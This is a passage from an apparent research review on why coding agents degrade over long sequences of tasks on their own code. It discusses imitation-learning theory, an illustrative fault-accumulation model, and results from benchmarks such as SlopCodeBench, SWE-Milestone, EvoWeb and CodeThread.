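In software, u varies widely between mistakes. A typing error that stops the program from starting wastes a minute, because the next run exposes it. Version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, also keeps u low for most edits, as long as someone notices the problem. The swallowed error in the Lyon import was easy to fix but hard to notice, so the import kept losing sales records every night. If an agent deletes records that have no backup, even a perfect expert can't recover them.

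### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on the demonstrations and all the situations labelled so far, and the cycle repeats.

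One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were similar and rarely showed the driver recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In another test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. A program that only copied the expert often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position absent from its training data. DAgger programs also got stuck at first, but they then learned how to get out from the expert's labels.

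In theory, DAgger replaces the quadratic bound with one close to uTε by lowering the error rate in the situations the learner itself encounters. It does not change u. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, being able to query an expert gives no improvement over plain copying. Knowing what the expert would do next does not help after a mistake that cannot be repaired.

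Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. To measure the problem, they first ran small "student" models and the stronger model they were trained to copy on ten bug-fixing tasks, 50 times each. At every turn, they compared numerical summaries of the student's and the stronger model's working histories. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. The theory predicts this pattern, but the measure covers the agent's whole history, including its reasoning and style, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean worse code.

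Lauffer and colleagues let a student model begin each task and switched to an expert model partway through. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over and fixed it. Training on the expert's part of such runs raised success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, by 13–14% relative to ordinary imitation.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method by mixing student and expert turns and collecting the expert's answer at every turn. Their smaller student, with 4 billion parameters, solved 27.3% of the issues, compared with 22.9% after ordinary imitation. They also measured how far its choices differed from the expert's in situations the student had reached itself. Under ordinary imitation, this difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training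 continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

Both experiments support the claim that an agent's early actions can lead it into situations it handles badly, but they used models far weaker than current commercial agents. They also tested single tasks, with no edits carried over from one to the next, so they don't show whether the same training would help an agent that inherits a project after fifty tasks.

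Within a task, a model can also do worse because it can see its earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Limiting the visible history to the most recent turns reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its own work did not remove it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size but absent when models reason at length before answering. A fresh session would also remove the old errors from view, but the model's changes to the repository would remain.

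### An illustrative model of accumulating faults

The theories so far describe distributions and wrong steps, while a software team is more likely to count faults. The following model is an invented illustration with made-up numbers. Let the stock be the number of faults in a project. Each task changes it as follows:

next stock = stock + a + b × stock − r × stock

Here a is the number of new faults that a task would add to a faultless project, and r is the share of existing faults that someone repairs during each task. The feedback strength, b, is the number of additional faults that each existing fault causes per task. In the Lyon example, the test that protected the swallowed error was one of these additional faults, because the agent would not have written it if the import had been correct. If b is zero, faults still add up, but existing faults do not cause new ones.

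Take a = 2 and start from zero faults:

| Feedback strength b | Repair rate r | After 10 tasks | After 50 tasks | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | Rises by 2 per task |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 100 | Rises by 2 per task |
| 0 | 0.03 | 18 | 52 | Levels off at 67 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 22 | 169 | Rises faster and faster |
| 0 | 0.10 | 13 | 20 | Levels off at 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 13 | 20 | Levels off at 20 |

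If repair (r) exceeds feedback (b), the stock approaches a/(r − b). If feedback exceeds repair, the stock grows exponentially. As with retraining, the long-run outcome depends on whether a factor, here 1 + b − r, is below 1.

Two pairs of rows in the table are identical because the stock of faults depends on b and r only through their difference. A project with no feedback and no repair has the same curve as one where existing faults lead to new ones and a team repairs them at the same rate. Strong feedback can therefore occur with a measured curve that flattens or one that rises steadily. To estimate b, researchers have to give an agent the same task in a clean project and in a faulty one, and count the new faults. With b = 0.05, a task adds 2 faults in a clean project and 3 in a project with 20 faults. Cuadron and Gupta make this kind of comparison by running the same requests on broken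 and clean repositories, though they measure failed requests instead of counting faults.

Short experiments can also miss runaway growth in faults. After ten tasks, the runaway project has 22 faults and the project with neither feedback nor repair has 20, a difference that ordinary variation between projects would hide. By task 50, the counts are 169 and 100.

Faults can also make later work worse without creating more faults. Suppose that b and r are both zero, but every existing fault adds a minute of work to each task. The total delay is about 41 hours over fifty tasks and 165 hours over a hundred, about four times as much, because it grows with the square of the number of tasks. Persistence alone produces this quadratic growth, which also appears in the imitation bound, but exponential growth requires faults that cause other faults.

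Remedies that are easy to confuse have different effects in the model. In the runaway project, if a single clean-up at task 50 removed every fault, the stock would return to 169 by task 100. Raising the repair rate to 0.15 instead, with no clean-up, would cut the stock to 38 within 20 tasks. A better AI model that introduced half as many new faults would only delay the problem, with the stock reaching 169 after about 75 tasks, unless it also had a lower b or repaired more.

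The model treats all faults as equal and keeps b and r constant. Real projects are less regular, since a team might repair more as the project gets worse, or give up. No published study gives values of b and r for a working project.

### What carries over to coding agents

A coding agent's weights usually don't change between tasks, so the theorems about retraining do not apply to it directly, but the concept of a fixed point does. Here the fixed point is the condition in which a project would settle if the same agent kept working on it, and Brown and colleagues would use that condition to judge the agent in the long run. SWE-bench Verified starts each task from code in an existing project, so it measures something closer to the first round. In the illustrative model, an agent with a repair rate of 0.15 has a fixed point at 20 faults. An agent with a rate of 0.03 has no fixed point, so a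 good score on its first tasks would not predict its performance on later ones.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) analyses a fixed model whose data shift in its favour. Users who get accurate predictions tend to stay and recruit others, while users who get poor ones leave. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for half of its users and 70% for the other half. Its average accuracy starts at 80% and climbs towards 90% as the second group disappears, although the model has not improved. Similarly, a coding agent's success rate could rise even while the codebase got worse, if people stopped giving it the kinds of tasks it fails at.

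People, after all, supply the tasks. Lee and Zrnic model mixtures of self-induced and external shift as

Dₜ = (1 − αₜ)D(θₜ) + αₜPₜ

where Pₜ is a source of data that the model cannot influence and αₜ is its share. A new tax rule that a shop's software must follow belongs to Pₜ. A bug report about the agent's own report page does not. Many requests fall in between, such as a feature that customers wanted anyway but that the team postponed because the code had become hard to change. For these, no single αₜ separates the agent's influence from everyone else's.

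The smoothness assumptions fit self-editing agents worst. Joint sensitivity requires small changes to have small effects, but edits are discrete, and deleting one character can stop a whole program from running. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee allows for such jumps, but it requires a learner that updates in response to its losses, and an agent with fixed weights does not. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially when actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, but because edits are discrete, the proof does not carry over to them.

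The imitation bound is also hard to apply to software, which has no single expert to copy. A departure from the developers' code is not always a mistake, so ε has no clear value.

Averages also hide how much edits differ in the damage they do. In the illustrative model, a = 2 could mean that every task adds two faults, or that each task has a 1-in-50 chance of adding a hundred, for instance by changing a function that the rest of the program relies on, and otherwise adds none. With no feedback or repair, the average after 50 tasks is 100 faults either way, but in the second case 36% of projects would have no faults and the rest would have a hundred or more. A study that followed only a few projects could miss the damaging edits, or mistake a single one for a steady decline.

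## Experiments in which agents extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks restore the developers' code before each task, which removes the agent's edits from the previous task. In 2026 several research groups instead left those edits in place and scored the project after every task.

### SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 programming problems by hand and split them into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty directory and extends its own program at each later one. Each checkpoint begins a new session, and only the agent's own files carry over.

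The specifications describe only behaviour that a user could observe, such as the output of a command. They prescribe no functions, classes or file layout, because such details would reveal part of the design. Agents see a few examples but none of the tests, so they have to work out many edge cases themselves.

A checkpoint counts as solved "in isolation" if the program passes all the tests that are new at that checkpoint. The core solve rate requires passing only the new tests for behaviour that the specification mentions or shows directly. The strict solve rate requires passing all new tests and all tests from earlier checkpoints.

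None of the 15 models tested passed all the checkpoints of any problem. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had the highest strict rate, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. It solved 55 checkpoints in isolation, so at 26 checkpoints all the new work was correct but the program failed an older test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate, 67.3%. Programs usually did the main thing a specification asked for and failed on some less obvious case.

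Strict scores can fall over the course of a project even if the agent works equally well throughout. An agent that misses one edge case at the second of eight checkpoints and never fixes it fails that checkpoint and the six after it, however good the rest of its work is.

The core rate covers only new behaviour, so this repetition doesn't affect it. Across the models, it fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Inherited code may be part of the reason, but the specifications also get harder. The code-search tool described earlier begins with plain text matching, and by the third checkpoint it has to match patterns in the parsed structure of a program. Also, if an agent crashes partway through a problem, all its remaining checkpoints count as failures. Orlanski and colleagues did not run the later checkpoints from well-written code, so their data don't show how much each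 cause contributed.

### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark's more distinctive measurements concern the structure of the code. The first is structural erosion, the share of a codebase's complexity held in functions that are already highly complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple "if". Orlanski and colleagues give every function f a mass that also depends on its number of source lines (SLOC):

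mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, and one large function with 64 lines and a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one also has a mass of 160, so erosion is 0.5. If an agent adds the next feature inside the large function, raising it to 100 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion increases to 0.65. If it writes two new functions instead, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 6, erosion drops to 0.43.

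Agents often chose the first option. In one code-search program, one function grew to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with a branch for every kind of search rule inside one loop. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a more extreme case in a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches.

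The second measure is verbosity:

Verbosity = (lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated) / (all lines of code)

A line counts once even if it is both wasteful and duplicated. The researchers wrote 137 search patterns to find wasteful lines, such as those that store a value in a variable the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' projects and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions increased from 3.6 to 23.7 over a project. Verbosity grew mostly because of duplicated code, whose share almost doubled, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

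### Comparison with human repositories

Programs written by people also become more tangled as they grow. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues calculated both measures for 473 maintained Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each.

| | Human repositories | Agents' projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
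| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Projects in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
| Projects in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

The difference in levels is large and doesn't seem to depend on how prominent a project is. Average erosion was 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with more than 10,000. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. One of them was Hugging Face's transformers library, which by design keeps a separate copy of similar code for each type of model.

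The growth rates are harder to compare. An agent's step adds a whole set of new features to a program started from scratch, while a step in a human repository is the gap between two randomly sampled commits, the first of which may come from a project that is already years old. The panel also leaves out projects that their owners abandoned, perhaps because the code had become unmanageable. The researchers chose the search patterns for verbosity partly to catch habits of AI agents, which biases that comparison against agents.

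### The prompt experiment

In the main runs, the prompt contained little more than an instruction to implement the specification completely. Orlanski and colleagues then tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, including oversized functions, heavy nesting and abnormal defensive checks. The "plan-first" prompt instructed the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then improve the code's quality.

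| Model | Prompt | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
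| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but quality then declined at about the same rate as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The only exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code quality was higher at the end than at the start. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%.

The anti-slop prompt still lowered average erosion by 0.22 to 0.28, which equals eight to eleven checkpoints of growth at the average agent's rate of 0.0264 per checkpoint. The longest problems have only eight checkpoints. A better prompt could therefore keep the code cleaner throughout a short project, but over fifty tasks the advantage would run out if erosion kept growing at that rate.

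Cleaner code was not more likely to be correct. The anti-slop prompt cut GPT 5.5's erosion by more than half, but the model's strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt changed other behaviour too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of erosion. Across the ordinary runs, however, erosion at one checkpoint also had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

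SlopCodeBench gives good evidence that the structure of agents' code gets worse as they extend it, but almost no evidence that this decay makes later work less correct, at least within eight checkpoints. The decay may make later work more expensive. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the start of a project to the end, although a larger program takes more reading even if it is well structured.

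### SWE-Milestone

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides results for the same tasks with and without accumulated edits, so researchers can measure how much those edits matter. It groups commits from seven open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the search program ripgrep, into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a coherent piece of development, such as moving a project to a new version of its database client. The developers' own solutions changed 570 lines on average.

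In the independent setting, the agent starts each milestone from the developers' code. In the continuous setting, it starts from one release of the project and then works through the milestones in its own copy. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted every milestone it depends on, even if those submissions were wrong. The agent can run the project's existing tests and write new ones, but it gets one submission per milestone and never learns the result.

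The score combines two quantities:

Recall = fixed / required

Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here "required" is the number of failing tests that should pass once the milestone is complete, and "fixed" is how many of them pass after the agent's work. "Broken" is the number of tests that should have kept passing but now fail. Recall therefore measures how much of the new functionality works, while precision falls when the agent breaks old features. The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower value.

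Leading models scored over 80% when they started each task from a clean snapshot. In the continuous setting, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the independent setting and 21.1% in the continuous one. No system completed more than 13.37% of milestones with every test passing, and most of those came early in the sequence. OpenHands' article *EvoClaw*, which uses the benchmark's original name, concludes that scores on isolated tasks overestimate how well an agent will perform when its earlier choices affect later tasks.

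The high clean scores partly reflect how the team prepared the tasks. An AI agent drafted each specification from the developers' finished code. Human annotators then had a strong coding agent attempt the milestone from a clean snapshot, and when it failed because the specification lacked information, they added it. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80–90% from clean snapshots. The annotators also replayed whole sequences to find missing dependencies, but they had more opportunity to remove obstacles that appear in clean code than those that arise only in an agent's own version.

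### Old failures and new work

Deng and colleagues kept running totals of recall and precision across the milestones. For the stronger models, cumulative recall rose in a nearly straight line, so agents completed about the same share of each new feature late in the sequence as early on. Precision fell at later milestones, so its cumulative curve flattened. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents keep their ability to build features but cannot stop regressions from accumulating.

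Such a pattern can arise without any decline in the agent's work. As the paper defines it, a test that the agent broke at milestone 3 and never repaired also counts as broken at milestone 4 and at every later milestone that requires it to pass. Take an invented agent that fixes 9 of the 10 required tests at every milestone, breaks two old tests each time and repairs none:

| Milestone | Old tests now broken | Recall | Precision | Score |
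|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 10 | 20 | 90% | 33% | 49% |
| 20 | 40 | 90% | 20% | 33% |

This agent would score 87% on every milestone if it started from clean snapshots. In terms of the earlier illustrative model, its feedback strength is zero because existing faults cause no new ones, but its score still falls to 33%.

Precision is especially sensitive to broken old tests because there are so many of them. An average milestone has 17 tests to fix and 6,218 to keep passing. If an agent fixes 15 of the 17 but breaks 1% of the old tests with one careless change, its precision drops to about 21%.

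The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall comes from broken old tests. In the best continuous run, average recall was 55.21%. If that agent had never broken an old test, its precision would have been 100%, and its score would have been between 55% and 71%, depending on how its recall varied between milestones. Its actual score was 38%, so broken tests account for about 17 to 33 points. Starting from a clean score of 80%, the other 9 to 25 points would come from lower recall.

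Recall must have fallen too, because an average combined score of 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%. This could mean that agents did worse new work in a damaged codebase, but it could also result from how the work was tested. An old fault that stops the program from compiling also prevents the tests for a correct new feature from running. The tests also come from the real projects, so they may depend on names and structures that the developers chose in an earlier milestone and the agent didn't.

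### Error chains

Deng and colleagues followed individual tests through the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see how failures spread. An error chain begins when a previously passing test fails, and it continues through later milestones until the test passes again or the run ends. At each milestone, they recorded whether the failure was new, inherited from earlier work or repaired, or whether the test could not run.

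As runs went on, inherited failures and tests that could not run made up a growing share of these events. This fits what Deng and colleagues call a snowball, but the invented agent above would produce the same trend. If faults reinforced each other, the agent would break more tests per milestone late in a run than early on, and the growing share of inherited failures doesn't show whether it did.

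The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the agent's changes with the developers' and judge what started each chain. About 57% of the events belonged to chains that started with a logic error, where the agent changed the right part of the program but did so incorrectly. The rest belonged to chains that started with a missing component or an unnecessary change. Each chain follows one test, so a single fault that breaks 500 tests produces 500 chains. The percentages therefore reflect how much damage the faults caused more than how many faults there were.

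Some poor edits do not start a chain. In nushell, a command-line program with its own scripting language, one task was to report an error whenever a script used "break" outside a loop. The developers added a check and exempted the one situation where it gave a false alarm. The agent instead suppressed the error for every block of code and deleted the function that checks whether the program is inside a loop. Its tests passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced "break". Any later task that needed the deleted function would have to rebuild it.

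### One long session

The two settings of SWE-Milestone differ in the agent's memory as well as in the code. In the continuous setting, the agent works through all the milestones in a single session, with instructions to rely on its memory of earlier tasks. In the independent setting, it has no such memory. The fall in scores therefore combines the effects of the inherited code and the long session.

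The continuous setting seems to help agents at first. Deng and colleagues compared the number of turns (rounds of model output and tool use) that agents took on the same milestone in each setting. During much of the first half of a sequence, agents in the continuous setting typically needed about 17% fewer turns, presumably because they already knew the repository. Towards the end they needed more turns, and some edited the same files repeatedly while others gave up early.

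Long sessions can also cause problems. When the conversation approaches the model's limit, the software around the model replaces older parts with a summary, which may leave out the reason for an earlier decision. In Claude Code this happens at around 160,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Deng and colleagues saw agents return to reading and searching the code right after these summaries. Models can also make more errors because their earlier errors remain in the conversation, which is the self-conditioning effect described in the previous section.

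A third setting would separate these influences by keeping the agent's code but starting a new session for each milestone. SlopCodeBench does this, so the structural decay it measures does not depend on a long conversation. However, SlopCodeBench has no clean-code comparison, and SWE-Milestone has no fresh sessions. The experiments in the next section address whether inherited agent code causes later failures when the session is held constant.

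### Web applications and continuous integration

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, October 2026) studies the kind of request that people without programming experience make. Its benchmark has 32 web applications with ten successive requests each. An agent keeps its code and conversation across all ten requests. After each request, a second AI agent tries out the application in a browser. From the second request on, this tester runs three tests of the new feature, one of how that feature works with an earlier one, and one of an earlier feature by itself.

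Their main measure, called Grade, allows for users who would give up after a bad result. A user with tolerance t, a number between 0 and 1, stops after the first request that scores below t, and all later requests then count as zero. If Q(t) is the average score such a user receives, then

Grade = ∫₀¹ Q(t) dt

which averages over all levels of tolerance. Suppose three requests score 1, 0.5 and 1. Users with a tolerance of up to 0.5 see all three and receive an average of 0.83. More demanding users leave after the second and receive 0.5. The Grade is 0.67. Like SlopCodeBench's strict rate, it makes an early failure reduce the credit for later work by design.

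Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade of the 14 models, 0.694, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 0.684. The lowest Grade was 0.162. Every model in a breakdown by type of test had its lowest Grade on tests that combined a new feature with an earlier one. These tests averaged 0.51, compared with 0.55 for tests of new features and 0.58 for tests of earlier features.

Earlier features therefore kept working more reliably in EvoWeb than in SWE-Milestone, but the evidence is weaker. EvoWeb checks one earlier feature after each request, while SWE-Milestone has thousands of old tests, and a feature can break and be repaired before EvoWeb checks it. Among the last three requests for each application, those that depended on more earlier features scored lower. Such requests may be harder in any codebase, and without runs that start from clean code, it is impossible to tell whether the agent's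 own earlier code lowered the scores.

Some failures show how an early design choice can limit later work. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave each page its own copy of the application's data. Each page could work by itself, but data added by a user's later requests never reached the pages that kept separate copies. Runtime errors also became more frequent as requests accumulated, although applications rarely failed to build.

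The agents in EvoWeb get no test results between requests. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a chance to correct themselves by imitating continuous integration. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories, with the versions in each pair an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent examines the tests that still fail and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent implements them. If the second agent breaks something, the first can make fixing it a requirement in the next round.

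Regressions, in which a change breaks a test that had passed, were still common. Most of the 20 models avoided them in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half. Chen and colleagues found that regressions became more frequent over the rounds for 12 of the 20 models and that each regression affected fewer tests for 11, but these counts are close to what chance would produce. They suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. If so, even a real increase in regressions would not necessarily come from damage to the code.

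### Scores of newer models

All of these benchmarks appeared in 2026, but AI companies have released several generations of models since the earliest results. The SWE-Milestone paper covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its best score of 38.03% came from an agent that is now well behind the leading ones.

SlopCodeBench has newer results. On 21 November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page included these runs, with GPT 5.5 from the original paper for comparison:

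| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | In isolation | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
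| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT 6 Astra has the highest strict rate so far, at 16.3%, but that is only 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT 5.5 solved. GPT 6 Astra solved 29 at medium effort, so a difference of three may mean little. The leaderboard did not yet include the most recent models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

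Verbosity is lower in most of the newer runs, and GPT 6 Astra's 0.16 is below the human-repository average of 0.19. The comparison is uncertain because Snorkel AI lists 205 distinct rules for wasteful code, while the original paper used 137. Erosion has not improved in the same way, and it depends heavily on how much reasoning a model does. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to extra-high effort lowered erosion from 0.70 to 0.50. As in the prompt experiment, the better structure did not come with more correct programs, and the strict solve rate fell from 14.3% to 12.8%.

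It is unclear what strict score is realistic. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they report no scores for human programmers, who might also miss edge cases that the specification only implies. The gap between the strict and isolated rates is easier to interpret. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all the new tests at 58 checkpoints, but at 30 of those its program failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint.

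## Experiments that compare agent-written, human-written and messy code

Some researchers study how inherited code affects an agent's next task by replacing the agent's earlier code with a human developer's. Others prepare a tidy and an untidy version of the same program.

### The two steps of CodeThread

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduces CodeThread, a method for splitting a benchmark task into two dependent ones. The original task consists of a real project, a reported issue, and tests that pass once the issue is resolved. The researchers delete the bodies of selected functions, keeping only their names and parameters. A language model describes what the functions should do, and a coding agent writes new bodies from that description. The agent then tries to resolve the original issue in two separate runs, one starting from the developers' code and the other from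 the project with the agent's versions of those functions.

The researchers keep a rewritten version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the issue. The two starting points therefore give the same results on these tests. If the agent succeeds less often when it starts from its own code, the cause is either chance or a difference that the tests didn't detect.

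The study tests Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all older than today's leading models. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of it, from SWE-bench Pro, whose changes are longer and often span several files, and from FeatBench, which asks for new features. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks that passed the filter for every model. Each cell in the table shows the share of issues resolved when starting from the developers' code on the left and from the agent's own code on the right.

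| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | 71.7% → 66.7% | 62.6% → 61.6% | 65.7% → 62.6% | 74.7% → 68.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1% → 50.0% | 46.9% → 50.0% | 62.5% → 59.4% | 65.6% → 62.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | 46.3% → 38.6% | 39.0% → 39.8% | 45.2% → 32.0% | 43.6% → 36.7% |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0% → 56.2% | 56.2% → 43.8% | 62.5% → 56.2% | 56.2% → 56.2% |
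| All (406) | 53.2% → 47.0% | 46.1% → 46.1% | 52.2% → 42.6% | 53.4% → 47.3% |

GLM had the largest drop, 13.1 points (34 tasks), on SWE-bench Pro. Agents did as well or better on their own code in four of the sixteen comparisons, but these differences were tiny. Claude gained one task on FeatBench, and GPT-5 gained one on the multilingual benchmark. Over all 406 tasks, GPT-5 resolved 187 issues from either starting point, while each of the other models lost between 25 and 39. The average drop across the four models was 5.5 points.

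Each model also has results for tasks that some of the others lacked. Most of these comparisons also favour the developers' code, but individual figures change a lot. Claude's drop on SWE-bench Verified shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.4, while GLM's on the multilingual benchmark grows from 3.1 to 13.8. On the shared tasks, the average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

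### Changed input checks and error handling

In the full results, the agent resolved an issue from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases. It succeeded only from the developers' code in 292 of them (64.3%) and only from its own code in 162. Chance alone would almost never produce so uneven a split if the cases were independent, but they are not fully independent because several can involve the same task.

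To find out what distinguished the two groups, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data. This model estimates how each of several features shifts the odds of an outcome. Four of the features measured how much longer or more complex the agent's rewritten functions were than the developers' originals. None of these four helped predict which starting point would succeed.

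When the agent's version of a function changed input checks or error handling, the odds that only the developers' code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). An increase of this size would raise a 60% probability to about 73%. A language model identified these changes by comparing the two versions of each function and labelling cases where the agent's version rejected different inputs, silently substituted a default value, or handled errors differently.

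In a C program that manages a cluster of servers, for example, the developers' function for moving a slot returns zero when the move fails, so the calling code can detect the failure. The agent's version checks the error message for certain words and, if it finds them, prints the error and continues. This closely resembles the swallowed error in the Lyon import. The behaviour remained after the agent's next edit and made a test for the later issue fail. In a TypeScript project, the agent's version gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the original lacked, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog. The agent repeated the property on a new option, and all nine tests for the later issue failed.

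This is weaker evidence than the odds ratio suggests. The regression tested twelve features, and even if none of them mattered, there would be roughly a 12% chance of at least one result this strong. Labels from another language model gave a similar ratio, 1.70, but for the same 405 cases, so this checks the labelling but doesn't independently confirm the pattern. The regression also leaves out every case where both runs succeeded or both failed, so it can't show how often a changed error check leads to failure. Together, its features explain little of the variation.

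The researchers also asked a language model to trace individual failures. It examined 262 issues that the agent resolved only when it started from the developers' code, and where the agent's rewritten functions differed from the developers' in more than style. In 85.9% of these issues, the difference remained fully in place after the agent's second edit. The model attributed the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and judged 74.4% of the failures unrelated to it.

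A low share would be expected if many of the split outcomes were due to chance. If chance explains all 162 cases in which only the agent's own code led to success, it should also explain about 162 of the 292 opposite cases, which leaves an excess of 130. The 54 traced failures would account for about 40% of that excess, and the rest would remain unexplained.

### Doubts about the comparison

Each agent ran only once from each starting point, so any single pair of results is weak evidence. The filter left between 186 and 233 of the 441 suitable SWE-bench Verified tasks for each model. For bug fixes, it keeps only cases where the agent's rewritten code still has the bug, and that code may not be typical of how the agent writes.

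As in SWE-Milestone, the tests come from the original developers and treat the original code's behaviour as correct. In one Python project, the developers' function rejects a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepts it and returns a result. Either behaviour might be reasonable in a function designed from scratch. Part of the 5.5-point drop could therefore come from differences from the original behaviour, which matter a great deal when other code relies on that behaviour and less when the agent is writing something new.

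Memorisation could also favour the developers' code, because the models may have seen public projects during training and know the original functions better than their own replacements. Pan and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, but they point out that such an advantage should persist when the agent's code passes all earlier tests. In those cases, they found no clear disadvantage for the agent's code. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for their own results, but does not rule it out for CodeThread, which used other models and tasks.

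Finally, CodeThread stops after two steps. The researchers expect the cost to compound over longer sequences, but their data can't show whether it does.

### Inherited code that fails its tests

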